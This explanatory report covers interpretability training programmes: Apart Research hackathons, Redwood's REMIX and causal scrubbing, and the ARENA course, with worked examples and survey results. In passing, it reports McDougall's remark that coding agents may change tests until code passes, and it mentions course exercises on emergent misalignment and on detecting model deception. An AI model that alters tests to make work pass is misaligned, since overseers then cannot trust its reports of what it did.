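Researchers at OpenAI later used an improved version of Foote's method in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) to measure how often explanations of a feature predicted activations that didn't occur. They chose it because checking this with GPT-4 was too expensive, but noted that it could capture only very simple patterns.

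### What happened after the weekend

At first, Apart mainly offered promising teams a fellowship, which included help turning a project into a paper. In late 2024 it added an intermediate stage, the Studio, where teams spend four to six weeks developing a hackathon idea into a research proposal. To apply, a team expands its report into a blog post, which Apart reviews. Teams have no obligation to continue after publishing the post, according to Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application*. The best Studio teams may then get a place in the fellowship, which in 2025 involved four to six months of part-time, remote work.

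Most entries don't become papers. By November 2025, Apart Research had counted 485 reports from 45 hackathons on all topics, and 22 peer-reviewed papers, or about one paper for every 22 reports. The true rate could be higher or lower, because some of the papers may not have started at a hackathon and teams may have published others without Apart's help. At least two of the 25 entries from November 2022 led to papers. In January, teams answered a question on the entry form about whether they wanted to work towards publication, and it appears that five said yes, eight maybe and two no.

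### Unreliable results, or a cheap test of fit?

Nanda's comments on the January winners give some support to the obvious complaint that weekend research leaves no time for checking results. Chris Mathwin and Guillaume Corlouer found a circuit for gendered pronouns that kept 65 per cent of GPT-2 Small's performance with only 5 per cent of its pairs of heads and token positions. Nanda suspected that the 5 per cent sounded more impressive than it was, since most positions in the sentence probably didn't matter. In *Automated Identification of Potential Feature Neurons*, Lo used GPT-3 to describe what neurons respond to. One judge looked up a neuron and found that it fired on the 1 in "Page: 1" in one particular document format, which was much more specific than Lo's description.

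Joseph Miller and Clement Neo, also winners in January, found one neuron in GPT-2 Large that was crucial for predicting "an" rather than "a". They patched activations between a prompt about picking fruit from an apple tree and one about a lemon tree. Nanda found that experiment convincing and the rest of the notebook weaker. Neo later explained that patching showed the neuron's importance only for that prompt, so the pair had also studied its output weights and its activations on more varied text. In their later write-up, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, they said they still couldn't fully explain how the model chooses between the two words.

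Teams can reduce the problem by choosing a question with a known answer. At a later jam in 2023, one team worked on two puzzles by the researcher Stephen Casper, who had trained networks on secret labelling rules and challenged people to recover them. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes how the team submitted an early version on Sunday and added stricter tests afterwards, including causal scrubbing. Casper could also confirm whether the team had found the right rule, but nobody can confirm an explanation of a neuron in GPT-2 this way.

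Apart argues that a weekend lets people find out whether they like research, and are any good at it, without leaving a job or moving to another city. Apart can then select people by what they produce, and describes the programme as having "a wide entry and a narrow exit". This case for the format doesn't depend on every result being right. Nanda later used a longer test of this kind, a two-week sprint in pairs, to select people for MATS, a mentored fellowship. In 2025, Apart put the cost of a new hackathon at about $12,500 for at least 300 people, or at most $42 each, compared with about $5,000 to support one fellow.

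Some people did find a career this way. Philip Quirke, whose weekend hypothesis about addition led to two papers, was an IT professional with no AI experience before joining Apart's programmes. Hoelscher-Obermaier became Apart's research director, and Neo joined its staff part-time. But Apart selected these success stories, and it admits it tracked little data on participants at local sites. In the survey after the November 2022 event, participants' average estimate of their chance of working on interpretability rose from 52.5 to 60 per cent. Only 28 people answered, and they had just spent an enjoyable weekend at the event. A weekend is plausibly a good test of interest, but there is little evidence that it predicts who will become a good researcher.

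### Sprints in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, the events had grown much larger, and interpretability was only one of many topics. Apart Research nearly ran out of money that June and appealed for $954,800 to continue for another year. In the appeal, it listed "diminishing returns on novelty" from hackathons among the risks. That November, it announced its largest event so far, with over 1,000 participants, 15 local groups and more than $20,000 in prizes.

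Apart also began to connect sprints to academic workshops. More than 500 people took part in a January 2026 sprint on AI manipulation and submitted 70 projects, and the best teams could present posters at a workshop in Paris the next month. *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to repeat this with a three-day event in April. The organisers had recruited more than 40 judges, compared with two in November 2022, and planned to check submissions for dangerous information before releasing them.

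The fellowship also changed. Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey*, a profile of Apart's chief executive, describes the 2026 version as six to eight weeks of full-time, in-person work, which is harder to combine with a job.

At the Bogotá site of one recent sprint, 25 of the 33 people who came on Friday submitted a report, and the organiser says most had never done AI safety research. The site cost about $104 per person, excluding the organiser's unpaid time and the prizes and judging that Apart paid for.

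Interpretability weekends also continued on a smaller scale. In June 2026, volunteers scheduled *Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4* (2026) on the chat platform Discord, with no prizes and with participants voting on the entries.

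## REMIX: Redwood Research's month-long group project, winter 2022–23

In the winter of 2022–23, Redwood Research tried a longer format than the weekend hackathon, which had left teams little time to check their results. It planned to bring a large group of newcomers to Berkeley for at least a month for the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, or REMIX. They would explain many behaviours of language models in parallel, as a few Redwood researchers had just done for one behaviour, indirect object identification (IOI), and everyone would check their results with the same strict test.

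### The plan

Nadeau and colleagues (2022) announced the programme that October in *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*. They expected to accept 30 to 50 people, most of whom would come in December, January or both. Redwood would cover housing and travel, and pay participants for their time, though the announcement didn't give a figure.

Applicants had to be comfortable with basic Python, linear algebra and a numerical library such as PyTorch. They didn't need interpretability experience, and anyone who didn't understand transformers would first work through preparatory material and build one. Redwood was especially keen on people who had done empirical science in any field, such as economics, biology or physics. The daily work would be to think of all the ways a model might produce a behaviour and narrow them down by experiment, a habit people can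 learn in other fields. Applicants filled in a form, took programming tests and had an interview. They didn't have to bring a research plan, because Redwood staff would direct the research by default. Redwood couldn't guarantee work visas, so the programme was easier to join for people who already lived or studied in the United States.

It is unclear how many people took part. Critics later put the number at 30 to 50, but the announcement gave the same range, so theirs may not be an independent count. The programme's page on Redwood Research's website gives no number.

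The first week followed the format of Redwood's earlier Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB). In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt recall that about 40 people came to Berkeley in December 2021 for three weeks of intensive machine learning. Shlegeris, then Redwood's chief technology officer, wanted to recreate a web-development bootcamp he had attended at 19, where learners could get help as soon as they were stuck and so keep programming for hours. He thinks that perhaps a majority of MLAB's participants now work on AI safety, but that many of them would have done so anyway. ARENA, a later bootcamp in London, also teaches through intensive coding.

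During REMIX's training week, participants would work in pairs through a prepared curriculum. On Monday they would learn to use Redwood's software for editing a model's internals. On Tuesday they would reproduce known results about induction heads, and on Wednesday they would test those results with causal scrubbing, Redwood's new method for checking explanations. On Thursday they would study a small model that checks whether brackets balance, and on Friday they would work on parts of the IOI study. By the end of the week, a novice would have repeated much of Redwood's own recent research. Small groups would then study new behaviours, probably in GPT-2 Small, and spend part of their time criticising each other's findings.

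### Causal scrubbing on a small example

An explanation of a model implies that some differences between inputs don't matter. Causal scrubbing tests the explanation by swapping activations between inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap shouldn't matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduces the method with a toy model much like the one below.

The model takes three numbers from 0 to 9 and should output "true" if the first or second is greater than 3. Three internal parts, A, B and C, pass their results to a fourth, D, which produces the output.

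1. State the hypothesis. Someone claims that A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second number, and D answers "true" if either check succeeds. According to this hypothesis, C and the third number don't matter.
2. Work out which inputs are interchangeable at each part. If the claim is right, A treats 5 and 8 alike, because both are greater than 3. Its activation on one input with a first number above 3 can therefore replace its activation on any other. C's activation can come from any input at all.
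3. Resample the activations. Start with the input (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "true". Choose a random input with the same answer, say (8, 0, 4), which passes A's check but fails B's. Then take A's activation from a random input that passes A's check, such as (6, 1, 9), and B's from one that fails B's check, such as (2, 3, 5). Take C's from anywhere. (The full method also randomises the numbers that A and B supposedly ignore.)
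4. Measure how much performance survives. Let D combine the three activations, and compare its answer with the right answer for (5, 6, 7). Repeat this for many inputs.

If the hypothesis is right, D still outputs "true", although none of its information came from the original input. Suppose instead that someone wrongly claims that only the first number matters. B's activation then comes from a random input. If all numbers are equally likely, the first is greater than 3 in 60 per cent of cases, and the model still gets these right. In the other 40 per cent, its output depends on the second number of an unrelated input, which falls on the same side of the threshold as the real one with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. Its accuracy is therefore 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.52 = 0.808.

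An accuracy of 81 per cent sounds good, but 84 per cent of all the right answers are "true", so even randomly shuffled answers would be right 0.84² + 0.16² = 73.1 per cent of the time. Redwood dealt with this in its bracket experiments by setting the normal model's performance at 100 per cent and performance with shuffled answers at 0. It used loss, but the same calculation with accuracy gives

score = (0.808 − 0.731) / (1 − 0.731) ≈ 0.29

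The false hypothesis recovers only 29 per cent of the performance, while the correct one recovers all of it.

In the IOI study, Wang and colleagues had replaced activations with their averages. Redwood preferred activations from other inputs because a part of the model may never produce its average activation, and the rest of the model may react to that value unpredictably. A resampled activation is unrelated to the current input, but it is a value that the part does produce.

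Redwood's explanations of real networks did less well than the correct hypothesis in the toy example. One network classified strings of brackets as balanced or unbalanced, and Redwood claimed that it relied mainly on three attention heads. Two checked that the string began with an opening bracket and had equal numbers of each kind, and the third checked that no bracket closed before it had opened. When the researchers added an account of how the first two heads got their information, the hypothesis recovered 88 per cent of performance. It recovered 84 per cent with an account of the third head instead, and 72 per cent with both. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail.

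A simple version of the usual explanation of induction heads recovered 35 per cent in a two-layer model. The researchers raised this to 86 per cent by adding details, such as allowing the head to match three consecutive tokens rather than one.

### Why Redwood wanted a shared test

Before causal scrubbing, a reviewer had to understand a behaviour and its proposed explanation in depth, then judge whether the evidence was good enough. This was slow even for a few experienced researchers. Nadeau and colleagues would have expected fairly unreliable results from dozens of novices working this way, and they saw the lack of a clear standard of evidence as a big obstacle to working in parallel.

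Causal scrubbing could make reviewing much faster because participants would write their hypotheses in a fixed form and a program would derive the tests. They could explore a model with any technique, but Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious research submitted for internal review. Participants could also use its score while they worked, starting with a vague hypothesis and checking how much performance they lost with each added detail.

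A low score is evidence against a hypothesis, since the model's performance depended on something the hypothesis treated as irrelevant. A high score doesn't confirm the hypothesis, though. In the toy example, suppose the first number is always 1, 2, 8 or 9. "Greater than 3" and "greater than 5" then divide the inputs the same way, so the test can't show which of them A checks.

An incomplete explanation can also score too well. If a hypothesis about the IOI task leaves out the negative name movers, scrubbing disrupts these heads, which normally suppress the right name, and the resulting improvement can hide other omissions. Scheurer and colleagues (2023) demonstrated a related problem in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, using artificial examples where they knew the right explanation. Scrubbing under a false hypothesis can lower the loss on some inputs and raise it on others. If the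 loss falls from 1 to 0.5 on half of the inputs and rises from 1 to 1.5 on the rest, the average stays at 1 and the hypothesis passes.

Nanda worried in a comment on Redwood Research's post that the test might set the bar too high for a legitimate circuit, but also wanted to learn from REMIX how often "well-meaning people can find false positives".

### The greater-than circuit

At least one substantial paper came out of the programme. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where a sensible continuation is a two-digit number greater than 32. Hanna and Liu say in a footnote that they did the work as part of REMIX. Alexandre Variengien, who had co-written the IOI paper, supervised them.

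They generated 10,000 sentences from a template with 120 nouns. To measure performance, they added up the probabilities of all the end years after the start year and subtracted the probabilities of all the others:

probability difference = P(later years) − P(same or earlier years)

GPT-2 Small averaged 81.7 per cent. If it had put all its probability on two-digit years, that score would mean about 91 per cent on valid years and 9 per cent on invalid ones. A model could get a perfect score by always answering 99, so the researchers also checked that the probability rose sharply just after the start year.

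They found the circuit with path patching, the route-by-route method from the IOI study. For each sentence, they made a corrupted version in which the start year ended in 01. A part that normally favours years after 32 will favour years after 01 when given this version, so the model will make more mistakes if that part matters.

Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first patching the direct effect of every attention head and of each layer's neurons. The neurons in the last four layers mattered most. Neurons get no direct input from earlier positions in the text, so other components had to supply the start year. The team patched the routes into these neurons and found a small group of heads that attend to the start year and copy it to the end of the sentence. The full circuit has seven heads and the four layers of neurons.

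They then gave the real sentence to the circuit and the corrupted one to the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7 per cent, nearly nine tenths of its original value. When they swapped the two inputs, it fell to −36.6 per cent, meaning the model gave invalid years more probability than valid ones. Together, the two tests are good evidence that the circuit accounts for most of the model's performance on this task.

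It is less clear how the neurons compare two numbers. No single neuron in the eleventh layer could do it, but the ten most important together roughly computed "greater than". The model's activations also arranged the years in order, which could plausibly support the comparison, but when the researchers removed the year information that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs, the probability difference only fell to 64.7 per cent.

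Hanna and colleagues also found that the circuit explained most of GPT-2's performance on prompts about a price range and a differently worded span of years. But GPT-2 also used the circuit when a prompt gave the year something ended and asked for the year it started, and it wrongly predicted a later year. The team concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorised answers and a general understanding of numbers.

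This is a strong result for a project that began in a month-long programme, but it isn't a typical beginner's project. Hanna and Liu were already at universities, and Hanna was first author of another paper on language model internals that appeared that spring. They had an experienced supervisor, and Redwood kept giving them computing and travel support after REMIX. The paper's main evaluation uses path patching rather than causal scrubbing. Path patching tests which connections matter, but it tests claims about what each part represents less strictly.

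REMIX contributed less directly to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which automates much of the kind of search Hanna and colleagues did step by step. Its acknowledgements thank Redwood for support through REMIX and credit Oliver Hayman with work on an earlier prototype during the programme. Redwood also released its software and some of the training material, which Scheurer and colleagues used in their study of causal scrubbing.

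### Shlegeris's warning about "streetlight interpretability"

The announcement openly argued against the research it was advertising. Redwood had chosen the behaviours it studied earlier because it expected them to be easy to explain. Shlegeris called this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a person who searches for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

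Shlegeris suspected that most of a model's performance came from "huge piles of correlations and heuristics", and that tasks with simple mechanisms, such as IOI and forming acronyms, were probably exceptions. That would weaken the case for starting with easy tasks, because participants could explain many such behaviours, and test each explanation carefully, but still learn little about the rest of the model.

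Shlegeris's evidence was Redwood's attempt to explain how small models choose between "is" and "was". Ryan Greenblatt, who led this work, picked the question because the choice has a relatively large effect on a model's overall performance. He divided the model's calculation into terms for the effects of single words, pairs of words and larger combinations, then read large amounts of web text to see what each term did. Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe the result as a long list of small rules and corrections with no simple summary. Redwood never published most of this work, and the models had only two to four layers, so outsiders can't easily judge how far the conclusion extends.

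Shlegeris still thought the easy cases worth studying. Each new example had so far been useful or interesting, though Shlegeris thought it plausible that new examples would become less so after about ten more. Shlegeris guessed that the research would justify the resources spent on it, but acknowledged strong reasons for doubt, and wrote that the decision to run REMIX also depended partly on training people and gaining experience of large projects. Redwood also hoped to hire some of the participants.

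### Criticism in 2023

At the end of March 2023, anonymous outside critics published a long assessment of Redwood. They wrote, on the basis of conversations, that many REMIX projects had too little research mentorship and failed in predictable, avoidable ways. They also reported that Redwood didn't intend to pursue this line of research beyond the next six months, and questioned whether the programme had been justified even on optimistic assumptions. In a later comment, they estimated that as much as 25 to 30 per cent of Redwood's spending had gone on scaling up projects, including REMIX, before it had a clear research agenda it was confident in.

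Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, objected that their way of judging research would make any ambitious programme look bad, especially early on. After a project fails, someone can nearly always argue that the failure was obvious in advance. Steinhardt was mainly defending an earlier Redwood project on making classifiers robust. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied that most of the organisation's expected value came from futures where it produced more valuable research per dollar than it had so far.

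Neither reply dealt with mentorship at REMIX. The critics' claim is plausible but hard to check, because they didn't identify the failed projects. Novices could use causal scrubbing to find out that an explanation was wrong, but they would still need help choosing a question and deciding what to try next. Hanna and Liu, whose project succeeded, had a supervisor who had already done this kind of research.

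### Why Redwood left interpretability

The critics were right that Redwood was changing direction. The people running REMIX were losing confidence in interpretability research while participants were learning how to do it. Greenblatt says in the podcast that he and Shlegeris were already much more pessimistic about interpretability before the programme began. Shlegeris remembers walking around the empty classroom during a week-long break, around December 2022, and wondering whether mechanistic interpretability made sense.

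In early 2023, Redwood turned to problems where access to a model's internals might give an advantage over studying its behaviour alone. Its results with causal scrubbing were one of the main reasons. Redwood had applied the method to a number of published explanations and found the scores unimpressive. Shlegeris and Greenblatt had also looked for practical problems that required a detailed human-readable explanation of a model, and kept finding easier ways to approach them.

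Low scores don't necessarily mean the explanations were useless, as Shlegeris admitted in a comment some months after publishing the method. Shlegeris called it a substantial mistake to have expected to know how to interpret the numbers. A hypothesis that recovers half of a model's performance might be missing only minor factors, or it might be too incomplete to be useful. Shlegeris suggested judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that fool the model.

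In a later review, Shlegeris still considered causal scrubbing the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation covers, but regretted that Redwood had researched interpretability at all. Few others had adopted the method, and Shlegeris suspected this was partly because it is tedious to implement and makes people's explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that it had worked reasonably well on small models. For example, a hackathon team used it to check its answers to Stephen Casper's puzzles.

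On the podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt agree that Redwood should probably not have done interpretability. Shlegeris adds that if Redwood was going to study models' internals, it should have started with the simplest informative experiments nobody had run, then moved on to harder ones. Nanda gave beginners similar advice in his list.

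## ARENA: a five-week course in London and a free curriculum

REMIX gave its participants one week of exercises before they started research. Participants in ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, spend three or four weeks on coding exercises with known answers and only the last week on a project of their own. About 30 people at a time take the course at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that several AI safety organisations share. ARENA had run it eight times by the summer of 2026 and scheduled a ninth for October. Anyone can also work through the exercises online for free.

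### How the curriculum grew

Callum McDougall, ARENA's founder, wrote some of the field's first tutorials, including *Induction heads illustrated*, from January 2023, and an introduction to the TransformerLens library. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda, who wrote the library, recommends McDougall's introduction as gentler than the notebook itself.

Much of the early curriculum was adapted from other people's material. Most of the first chapter is based on exercises from MLAB, Redwood's earlier bootcamp, and several parts of the transformers chapter started as Nanda's notebooks. In *How ARENA course material gets made*, McDougall describes how to turn a paper into exercises. McDougall first finds working code and then reproduces the main results, which took one intense weekend for each of three sets of exercises. McDougall then divides the code into functions that each test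 one idea, and writes hints for the places where the replication got stuck. For example, the indirect object identification (IOI) paper needed several versions of path patching, so the first exercise uses the simplest, which measures a component's direct effect on the end of the residual stream.

McDougall looked for topics that researchers were still working on and that didn't need much computing power. The curriculum left out one influential technique, partly because McDougall thought students wouldn't find it very satisfying to carefully carry out an exact algorithm. That is reasonable for a teacher, but it means the curriculum favours the parts of interpretability that are enjoyable to learn.

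The second course ran for six weeks in May and June 2023. O'Rourke and McDougall report that it had 24 days of teaching: five on the basics of neural networks, eight on transformers and interpretability, seven on reinforcement learning and four on training large models across many processors. Participants liked the interpretability chapter best, but the organisers concluded that it took up too much of the course. They had given it so much time partly because beginners could start on it easily. They also partly attributed interpretability's popularity among new researchers to "the abundance of educational material from programs like ARENA". If so, the courses helped to steer people into the field as well as serving those who had already chosen it.

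Later courses were shorter and more varied. By the fourth, in September 2024, ARENA was advertising a course of four to five weeks. The 2025 and 2026 courses have an optional week on neural networks, then one week each on transformers and interpretability, reinforcement learning, and evaluations (tests of what a language model can do or tends to do), followed by a project week. The time spent on interpretability has so fallen from eight days to five.

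In early 2026, ARENA announced the largest expansion of its material so far. Most of the new material is in a chapter on "alignment science", which covers topics such as emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave much more widely. The interpretability chapter gained exercises on three newer methods. ARENA used to tell people to fill in the exercises without AI help, but McDougall now leans towards recommending that more people use language models to get through the material faster and complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile.

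McDougall's best argument for doing the exercises, even though a coding agent can reproduce a paper, is that they include experiments that go wrong. In one, students get a failed attempt to steer a model's behaviour and have to work out why it failed. McDougall argues that agents write decent code on the first pass, but may change the tests until the code passes if someone asks them to keep improving it.

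### The interpretability week

On a typical day, participants hear a lecture in the morning and then work through exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants they can call over through a chat channel. A short daily form asks how the pairing went, and an algorithm uses the answers to choose the next pairs. In June 2026, during the eighth course, the week covered the following:

- Transformers. Participants build a small one from scratch, then train it and generate text with it.
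- TransformerLens and induction heads. They learn to read and change a model's activations, and use this to find induction heads.
- Indirect object identification. They reproduce the main results of the study by Wang and colleagues, including the search for the circuit.
- Superposition and sparse autoencoders. They study superposition in a tiny artificial network, try to separate its features with a sparse autoencoder, and then examine one trained on a language model.
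- Linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, for example to tell whether the model has just read a true or a false statement. A related exercise, inference-time intervention, shifts the activations in a chosen direction while the model runs to see whether its answers change.
- Activation oracles. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions in plain English about another model's activations. Participants assemble one from its parts and use it to compare a model before and after further training.
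- Attribution graphs. An attribution graph shows which features influenced which others, and finally the output, on one prompt. Participants calculate the connections themselves and remove the weak ones before they use a library that does it for them.

The eighth ARENA course added activation oracles and attribution graphs. Its report also lists probes as an addition, although they had been on the timetable since at least 2025. The change was probably to the exercises, which now reproduce two papers on detecting falsehood and deception.

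Five days isn't enough for all this material. McDougall estimates that each of the new sets takes one or two days, and some participants said that they and others had got only about halfway through the week's work. After the sixth course, some had suggested spreading it over two weeks. The announcement for the ninth course lists steering, probes and "pragmatic interpretability", which judges methods by whether they help with a practical problem. Induction heads and IOI are still on the list, but sparse autoencoders are gone and superposition is now optional.

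### Finding an induction head

Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic, out of frustration with the tools available outside large companies. Existing open software was good for training and running models but gave little access to their internals. Nanda modelled the library on Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool, and tried to minimise the time between having an idea and seeing a result. The induction-head exercise is a good example of this quick feedback.

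You pick 50 tokens at random and write the list twice, so the model sees 100 tokens. You then measure the loss at each position, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token.

In the first copy, the earlier tokens contain no clue to the next one. GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If it gave them all the same probability, the loss would be

loss = −ln(1 / 50,257) = ln(50,257) ≈ 10.8

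The measured loss won't be exactly 10.8. When every token is equally likely, an even guess gives the lowest average loss, and any preference raises it. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even guess has a loss of ln(2), or 0.69, but a model that gives one token 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent has an average loss of (0.11 + 2.30) / 2, or about 1.2. GPT-2 has strong preferences because it learned from ordinary text. A tutorial for Penzai, another library for examining models, warns that Google's Gemma tends to get confused by random tokens for the same reason. The TransformerLens notebook also picks from only 9,000 of the tokens, so a model that guessed evenly among just those would have a loss of ln(9,000), or 9.1. The figure of 10.8 is best treated as a reference point, the loss of a model that guesses evenly across the whole vocabulary.

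The first token of the second copy is just as hard to predict, since nothing indicates that the list is about to repeat. After that, each token follows the same token as it did in the first copy, so a model that can continue a repeated pattern should get most of the other 49 right. If it gives the correct token a probability of 90 per cent, its loss is only 0.11. In the notebook, GPT-2 Small goes from "terrible to very good" at the halfway point.

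The tokens have to be random because the model might have memorised an ordinary phrase. It could predict "Jordan" after "Michael" without using the first copy. This list of 50 tokens almost certainly never appeared in its training data, so a low loss on the second copy must come from using the first.

Two attention heads do this together. Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan twice. At the first mention, a "previous token head" copies information from "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". When "Michael" appears again, the induction head uses that information to find the position of "Jordan", attends to it, and copies "Jordan" to the output. The induction head has to be in a later layer because it uses the previous token head's output.

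The learner can find the induction head as follows:

1. Save the activations. One command runs the model and returns a cache of everything it computed. This includes a grid of attention weights for each head, with 100 rows for the positions that attend and 100 columns for the positions they attend to.
2. Work out where an induction head should attend. Take the shorter list A B C D E A B C D E. At the second B, the seventh token, the head should attend to the token after the first B, which is C, the third. That is four places back, one less than the length of the list. With 50 tokens, it is 49 places back.
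3. Score every head. For each one, average the attention weight that positions in the second copy give to the position 49 places back. A perfect induction head would score 1. A head that spread its attention evenly over all the earlier tokens would score about 0.01.
4. Test the best candidate by switching it off. Set the head's output to zero, run the model again and see whether the loss on the second copy rises.

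The library's other main tool, the hook, is useful for the last two steps. A hook is a function that the learner attaches to a named activation, and it runs whenever the model computes that activation. It can simply read the value. The notebook attaches one hook to the attention weights in all 12 layers and keeps only a score for each of the 144 heads, which takes much less memory than a full cache. Head 5 in layer 5 scores extremely highly. (The library counts from zero, so this is the sixth head in the sixth layer.)

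A hook can also replace the value, which makes it possible to switch off a head. In the notebook, switching off an unrelated head in the first layer raises the loss on an ordinary sentence from 4.00 to 5.45. The typical probability of the right token therefore falls from about 1.8 to 0.4 per cent.

Step 4 matters because an attention score shows where a head attends, but not whether the model depends on that head. Even when the model uses the head, the loss may barely change in this step if backup heads compensate, as they do in the indirect object identification (IOI) task.

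The learner can repeat the search on another model by changing only the model's name in the code. Nanda's *Induction Mosaic* shows the scores of every head in about 40 open models. Learning to do this takes longer than running the code. In *Find the induction heads in GPT-2*, Wang, a self-taught learner, reports spending about eight hours on a similar exercise, mostly on ARENA's explanations and helper functions.

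The notebook also includes a warning for the IOI exercises that GPT-2 Small is biased toward common tokens, whatever the context. All else being equal, this bias makes "John" about 3.7 times as probable as "Mary". A learner who tests only sentences where "John" is the right answer will attribute some of the bias's effect to the circuit, so it helps to swap the names and average the results.

### Who gets in

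ARENA selects mainly for technical ability, especially in Python, and for how likely applicants are to work on AI safety rather than on AI in general, since the course teaches skills useful for both. It advertises mainly on a job board for high-impact careers, in AI safety channels and through its own mailing list, so most applicants already know something about the subject.

Applicants fill in a form, which should take no more than 90 minutes, then take a coding test and have an online interview. Those who get in do about eight hours of work before the course. ARENA pays for travel, housing and food but offers no stipend, so participants need to be able to go a month or more without earning.

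Competition has grown quickly. ARENA made 31 offers from about 280 applications for the sixth course, in September 2025, and 34 from about 370 for the seventh, in January 2026. The eighth, in May 2026, received 571 applications. ARENA's report gives the number of offers as both 30 and 35, but 35 fits better with the 27 people who started and the eight who couldn't come. If 35 is right, the share of applicants who got an offer fell from 11 to 6 per cent in under a year.

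The participants have also changed. O'Rourke and McDougall mention that many people on the 2023 course were undergraduates. In the eighth course, 12 of the 26 who finished had a PhD or were studying for one, in subjects including epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Eight were already in AI safety jobs, fellowships or independent research, or had recently finished a fellowship. ARENA says it is "not a true entry-level AI safety programme", but the exercises are still open to anyone.

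### What the surveys measure

ARENA asks all participants to rate their own skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert), shortly before the course and again on the last day. The reports on the autumn 2025 course and the one after it use almost the same questions as the latest report, so the results are easy to compare.

| | ARENA 6.0 (Sept–Oct 2025) | ARENA 7.0 (Jan–Feb 2026) | ARENA 8.0 (May–June 2026) |
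|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 280 | about 370 | 571 |
| Participants who finished | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| With or studying for a PhD | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Interpretability, before and after | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Finding circuits, before and after | 4.2 → 7.9 | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
| Estimated weeks to learn the interpretability material alone | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

(The reports are slightly inconsistent. The sixth course's also gives 3.4 as the starting score for interpretability, and the eighth's also gives 6.3 as the final one.)

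The gains are large and similar each time, so participants felt they had learned a lot. They were more confident about specific tasks than about the field as a whole. After the eighth course, 16 of the 26 gave themselves full marks for building a one-layer transformer from scratch, which is plausible after a week spent on transformers.

It is harder to tell how much they learned, because the reports include no test scores and no comparison group, such as applicants who just missed a place and studied on their own. Participants may also interpret the rating scale differently by the end of the course. Some in the sixth course said they had discovered how much they didn't know, so their first ratings had been too high and their gains looked too small. ARENA then started asking people how accurate their first ratings had been, which is a sensible check but still relies on self-assessment. In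 the seventh course, roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In the eighth, most thought their first ratings had been about right, though a significant minority thought they had been too low.

The survey shows that people felt confident about finding circuits after a week of exercises in which the circuits were already known. It doesn't support the claim in ARENA's report on the seventh course that the rise from 4.2 to 8.7 meant beginners had become "competent practitioners" who could contribute to interpretability research.

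The only figures that compare the course with anything else are participants' estimates of how long the material would have taken them alone, which they hadn't tried. The average estimate for the whole eighth course was 9.6 weeks, compared with five in London. The estimate for interpretability has fallen by about a third since the sixth course, and ARENA doesn't explain why. AI assistants may have made studying alone faster, or participants may have been thinking only of the part they had finished.

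One participant in the eighth course said the main benefit was "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", not speed. ARENA agrees that this is much of the value of teaching in person.

The 2023 survey had 16 responses and asked different questions, so its results can't show whether the teaching has improved. Participants gave the interpretability chapter a median of 9 out of 10 for both challenge and structure, but gave the chapters on reinforcement learning and large-scale training only 5 or 6 for structure. O'Rourke and McDougall wanted a better measure than self-reports, and proposed judging the final projects on criteria such as originality, depth of understanding and whether others could replicate them. Three years later, ARENA's reports still rely mainly on the surveys.

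### The project week

In the last week, participants do a small research project, the capstone, with staff guidance. ARENA encourages them to reproduce a paper related to the course and extend it if they can. For interpretability projects, it suggests using the methods from the IOI exercises to study another circuit, or improving path patching itself. These projects are realistic because participants by then have working code and a week's practice with it.

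The best projects from 2023 went further than the organisers had expected. Three of the four that O'Rourke and McDougall describe in detail studied models' internals. One team investigated how a network that solves mazes comes to pursue the wrong goal. Another, mentored by Variengien of the IOI study, traced how GPT-style models gather information across a long prompt. The third looked for directions in GPT-2 XL's activations that represent truth. Several participants kept working on their projects long after the course, so these results took more than a week. The organisers picked these projects as the most impressive, and the others may have been much more modest.

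A week is short for research, and part of it goes to careers advice. Participants in all three recent courses asked for more time. The eighth course added a hackathon, which gave them a second chance to run a small project from start to finish.

### Jobs that came before the course

ARENA also wants to speed up its participants' careers. At the end of the eighth course, six of the 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months. The report lists these jobs among outcomes that "represent an exceptional return into the AI safety talent pool".

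However, according to the same report's summary, all six had secured those jobs before the course began, so ARENA may have prepared them to do the work better but didn't get them hired. By the last day, six more participants were applying for particular jobs, and two of them had found the opportunity through being at ARENA and LISA. Eight others were applying more generally, five planned to, and one was heading for a neighbouring field. The report on the seventh course attributes one application for a particular job to ARENA.

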